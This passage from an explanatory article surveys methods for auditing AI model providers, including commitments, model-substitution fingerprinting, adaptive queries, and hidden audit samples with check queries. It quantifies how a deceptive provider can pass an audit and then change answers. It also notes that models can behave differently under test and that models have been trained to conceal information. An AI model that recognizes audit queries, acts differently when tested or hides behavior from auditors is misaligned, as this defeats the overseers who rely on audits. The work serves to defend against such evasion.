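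The check relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short code that the provider publishes in advance and can't later match to a different model. The auditor sends requests that look ordinary. After receiving an answer, it reveals itself and demands proof of how close the scores behind that answer are to the committed model's scores. The table combines the formula with detection rates that Guo and colleagues measured on math questions.

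| Fault | Share of requests affected (f) | Share of affected answers caught (r) | Queries for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in every affected answer | 10% | 100% | 29 |
| Visible in every affected answer | 1% | 100% | 299 |
| Llama 3 8B in place of Llama 3 70B | 10% | 42% | 70 |
| Qwen3 32B at lower precision | 10% | 1.3% | 2,303 |

These figures assume that one flagged answer is enough to reject the provider. But honest answers also differ slightly from the committed model's because of rounding in the hardware. Guo and colleagues estimate that the check flags fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers, though they extrapolated this from only a few thousand requests. To avoid rejecting an honest provider, their auditor requires four flags in a day. In the example with 3,000 checks, a dishonest provider gets three flags a day on average, and four or more only about 35 percent of the time.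 The auditor would need about 7,750 checks to catch it within a day with 95 percent probability. If the auditor instead made 3,000 checks every day for a month, the provider's chance of avoiding rejection would be about two in a million.

### Identifying the model from text alone

Most customers can't demand a cryptographic proof. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, study gateways, companies that resell access to other developers' models. They cite measurements in which about 46 percent of unofficial resellers' services failed a test of which model they were running.

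With their method, IRIS, the auditor asks the service for random digits or strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, which serve as a fingerprint. If the gateway sends a fraction f of requests to a substitute, and a fraction r of the substitute's answers would be highly unusual for the advertised model, the auditor again needs about 3/(f × r) queries for 95 percent certainty. With f at 10 percent and r at 50 percent, that is about 60 queries.

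In tests on 17 models, IRIS needed about 64 queries to detect a substitute model that handled 5 percent of requests, 32 for 10 percent, 16 for 20 percent and 8 for 40 percent. Halving the substitute's share doubled the number of queries. The doubling holds only when the substitute often gives answers that the advertised model almost never gives. If the two models behave alike, the auditor has to detect a small shift in the averages, and halving the share quadruples the number of queries.

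Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with a fixed budget of 80 queries and a substitute that handled 30 percent of requests. This version detected the substitute 85 percent of the time on average and raised a false alarm 1.7 percent of the time. The detection rate covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The models in the other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, in some cases because they were closely related.

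IRIS uses a small trial with known models to set the number of queries before contacting the suspect service. The auditor therefore knows in advance whether it can afford the audit, and can't keep querying until chance produces a suspicious result.

### Choosing the next query from earlier answers

Measuring the size of a fault usually takes more queries than finding an example of it. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of queries by choosing each batch based on earlier answers. They measure the gap between two groups in how well a model ranks texts, for instance how reliably it scores toxic comments above harmless ones.

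Their method trains two small language models to reproduce all the answers received so far. One has the largest gap that still fits those answers, and the other has the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. The next queries are the texts on which the two models disagree most. The table shows how many queries brought the average error down to a given level. The comparison method samples at random within each group.

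| Audited model | Average error | Random sampling | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment filter | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Comment filter | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

Hartmann and colleagues got the largest saving, a factor of 41, on a filter they had deliberately made unfair, with a gap of about 0.14. GPT-4.1-mini's gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 can be as large as the gap. On that model, the adaptive method did worse than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the result applies only to the chosen measure at one moment and doesn't certify that a system is fair.

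### Answers that change after the audit

A clean result can also be out of date as soon as the audit ends. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads and deleted the ads those searches brought up. The regulators' results then revealed little about the ads they had not searched for.

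Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company can change after it passes an audit. Their setting has three steps:

1. The company presents a model that gives a yes-or-no answer for every record in a dataset.
2. The auditor selects up to B records, sees the model's answers for them and certifies the model.
3. The company may then deploy a different model. The new model has to give the same answers on the B audited records, but it can give any answers on the rest.

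The auditor wants to limit the gap between two groups' approval rates. Let N be the number of records for which a changed answer would widen the gap, and let s be the size of the larger group. The main theorem is that, however well the auditor selects the records, the company can widen the gap by at least

**(N − B) / s**

as long as B is smaller than N. The proof is short. Each audited record prevents at most one harmful change, so at least N − B harmful changes remain possible. Changing one answer moves its group's approval rate by 1 divided by the size of the group, which is at least 1/s.

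For example, suppose a lender's model approves 60 percent of 5,000 men and 50 percent of 5,000 women, a gap of 0.10. The gap would widen if the model approved any of the 2,000 rejected men or rejected any of the 2,500 approved women, so N is 4,500. If an auditor checks 500 of these records, the gap could still rise by 4,000/5,000, or 0.80, to 0.90. A random sample of 500 from all 10,000 applicants would contain only about 225 of the 4,500 records, and the gap could still rise by about 0.855. To limit the increase to 0.05, the auditor would have to check 4,250 of the 4,500.

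The auditor does even worse if the sample must also represent the model accurately, because the auditor can't concentrate on the records that matter most. If the sample in this example must contain equal numbers of men and women and measure the gap to within 0.05, the company can widen the gap by at least 0.84.

### Why the audited answers don't constrain the rest

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that if the company can build a model with any combination of answers, no way of choosing queries, adaptive or not, beats random sampling. In that case, the auditor can't use the decision on one applicant to predict the decision on the next. If the auditor checks 5 percent of each group, the models that fit the answers have gaps anywhere in a range 1.9 wide, compared with 2 for the full range from −1 to 1.

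This removes the advantage of adaptive queries. Hartmann and colleagues could use just 144 queries because an answer about one text helped their small models predict the answers about others. If a company may change every unaudited answer independently, the audited answers no longer help predict the rest.

A company has less room to manipulate an audit when its model is simple. When Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues simulated audits of 10 percent of the records, linear models allowed very little manipulation on the two larger of their three datasets. The most flexible models allowed almost the full range of manipulation on two of the three. Verma and colleagues found that, on a dataset about criminal defendants, a company limited to logistic regression could barely widen the gap once the auditor had checked about 50 records. Language models are far more flexible than logistic regression,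 so the worst case is probably a better guide to them, though nobody has measured this.

Verma and colleagues considered only a single audit, and suggest that repeated audits or monitoring after deployment could reduce the problem. A commitment like the one Guo and colleagues use would prevent the company from replacing the model unnoticed, provided the auditor can still demand proofs afterward. Yadav and colleagues suggest giving the model to a trusted third party that answers the auditor's queries. They note that an auditor cannot detect when all the answers come from another model. Goyal and colleagues' simulated audits had a similar limit when the auditor saw only predictions.

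Neither a commitment nor a third party helps if the audited model itself behaves differently during tests. Some hidden behaviors provably cannot be detected with any feasible number of input-output queries.

### Reference answers the company doesn't know

An auditor can also compare a company's answers with data the auditor has collected. To audit content moderation, for example, the auditor could collect posts for which it already knows the right decision. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) analyzes an auditor that accepts the answers as honest only if their error on such a dataset is below a threshold.

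An audit provably fails if the company knows which answers the auditor will accept. The auditor must accept at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor would know the company is unfair before asking anything. A company that knows the standard can give that model's answers and appear both fair and honest. A public benchmark therefore can't protect an audit from manipulation.

If the auditor keeps the data private, the company has to guess. The more answers it changes to look fair, the more likely it is to exceed the permitted error. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that an honest company always passes, so the permitted error must be large enough to allow for ordinary mistakes. The larger it is, the more room a company has to hide unfairness.

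A regulator that takes its reference facts from the developer's training data has less of an advantage, because the developer has seen them too. The regulator can still keep secret which facts it will check.

### Audits that hide which answers matter

A company that knows the exact audit sample needs to change very few answers. With 400 queries divided equally between two groups, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate that two changed answers are enough to hide a gap of 0.01. Their remedy prevents the provider from finding out which queries are in the sample:

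1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers.
3. The auditor reads the answers to a random sample, using *private information retrieval*. This cryptographic technique lets someone look up entries in a database without the database's owner learning which ones.

Retrieving one answer from a database of one gibibyte takes about 0.12 seconds, so the secrecy costs little.

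The sample also includes some *check queries*, for which the auditor has answers from another source, such as human raters or the provider's public service. The public service seems safer, because an honest model can disagree with human raters.

We can calculate how likely the checks are to expose manipulation. Suppose the provider has changed m of n answers. A randomly chosen check query is then among the changed ones with probability m/n. The provider may recognize some checks and leave their answers alone, however. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues define q as the probability that the provider can't distinguish a check query from the others. One check therefore exposes the manipulation with probability qm/n and misses it with probability 1 − qm/n. If the checks are independent, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − qm/n)^k, which gives

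**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k**

Suppose the provider changed 50 of 1,000 answers and can't recognize any of the checks, so q is 1. With 60 checks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. If the provider recognizes half of the checks, the chance falls to 78 percent, and the auditor needs 119 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. If the provider changed only 5 answers, 60 checks detect this 26 percent of the time, even when q is 1. If the provider recognizes every check, no number of checks will detect the changes.

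Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues applied the formula to models trained on real datasets, assuming a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. The candidate set was twice as large as the sample. The table shows the chance of detection with 50 checks and q = 0.8.

| Dataset and groups | Gap | Share of smaller group | Sample known to provider | Sample hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 0.164 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
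| Credit card customers, by gender | 0.028 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card customers, by marital status | 0.009 | 46% | 8% | 15% |
| Social media posts, by language | 0.008 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same gap, but detection is about five times as likely in the third. When one group is very small, changing a few of its answers shifts its average a lot, so the provider needs to change fewer answers overall.

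Hiding the sample roughly doubles the share of answers that the provider changes. A random sample may show a larger gap than the candidate set, so a provider that wants to be confident of passing needs a safety margin, and in these calculations it removes the whole gap instead of half. But the underlying theorem shows only that this many changes are enough to pass with high probability, not that they are all necessary. A provider that accepted a greater risk of failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to detect.

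The method also protects only the queries in the candidate set. If those queries don't resemble what customers ask, the provider can pass the audit and still treat its customers unfairly.

### Errors without a bound

Dinur and Nissim's overseer can rebuild a table because every answer is within a known distance of the truth. A curator has a reason to respect such a limit, since researchers can't use counts that are far off. An evader can give its customers accurate answers and mislead only the auditor, so its answers to the auditor can be wrong by any amount. It can also choose its errors to support one false conclusion, and then methods that tolerate a minority of wrong answers may not help. The reconstruction guarantees therefore don't apply to an evader, even one that answers every query.

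Audits that hide their purpose can restore a different kind of limit, one on the number of false answers but not on how wrong each one is. If the provider can't tell the auditor's requests from its customers', it can't mislead the auditor without also giving customers false answers. The auditor can then use check queries to estimate the share of answers that are false. If 60 random checks all turn out correct and the provider could not recognize any of them, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 4.9 percent of the answers are false.

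The limit applies only to the kinds of questions the checks cover. Cywiński and colleagues trained models to conceal a user's gender, but not to give false answers about unrelated subjects. An auditor could check such a model on thousands of facts about history or chemistry and find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to include checks that involve the user's gender to expose the concealment.
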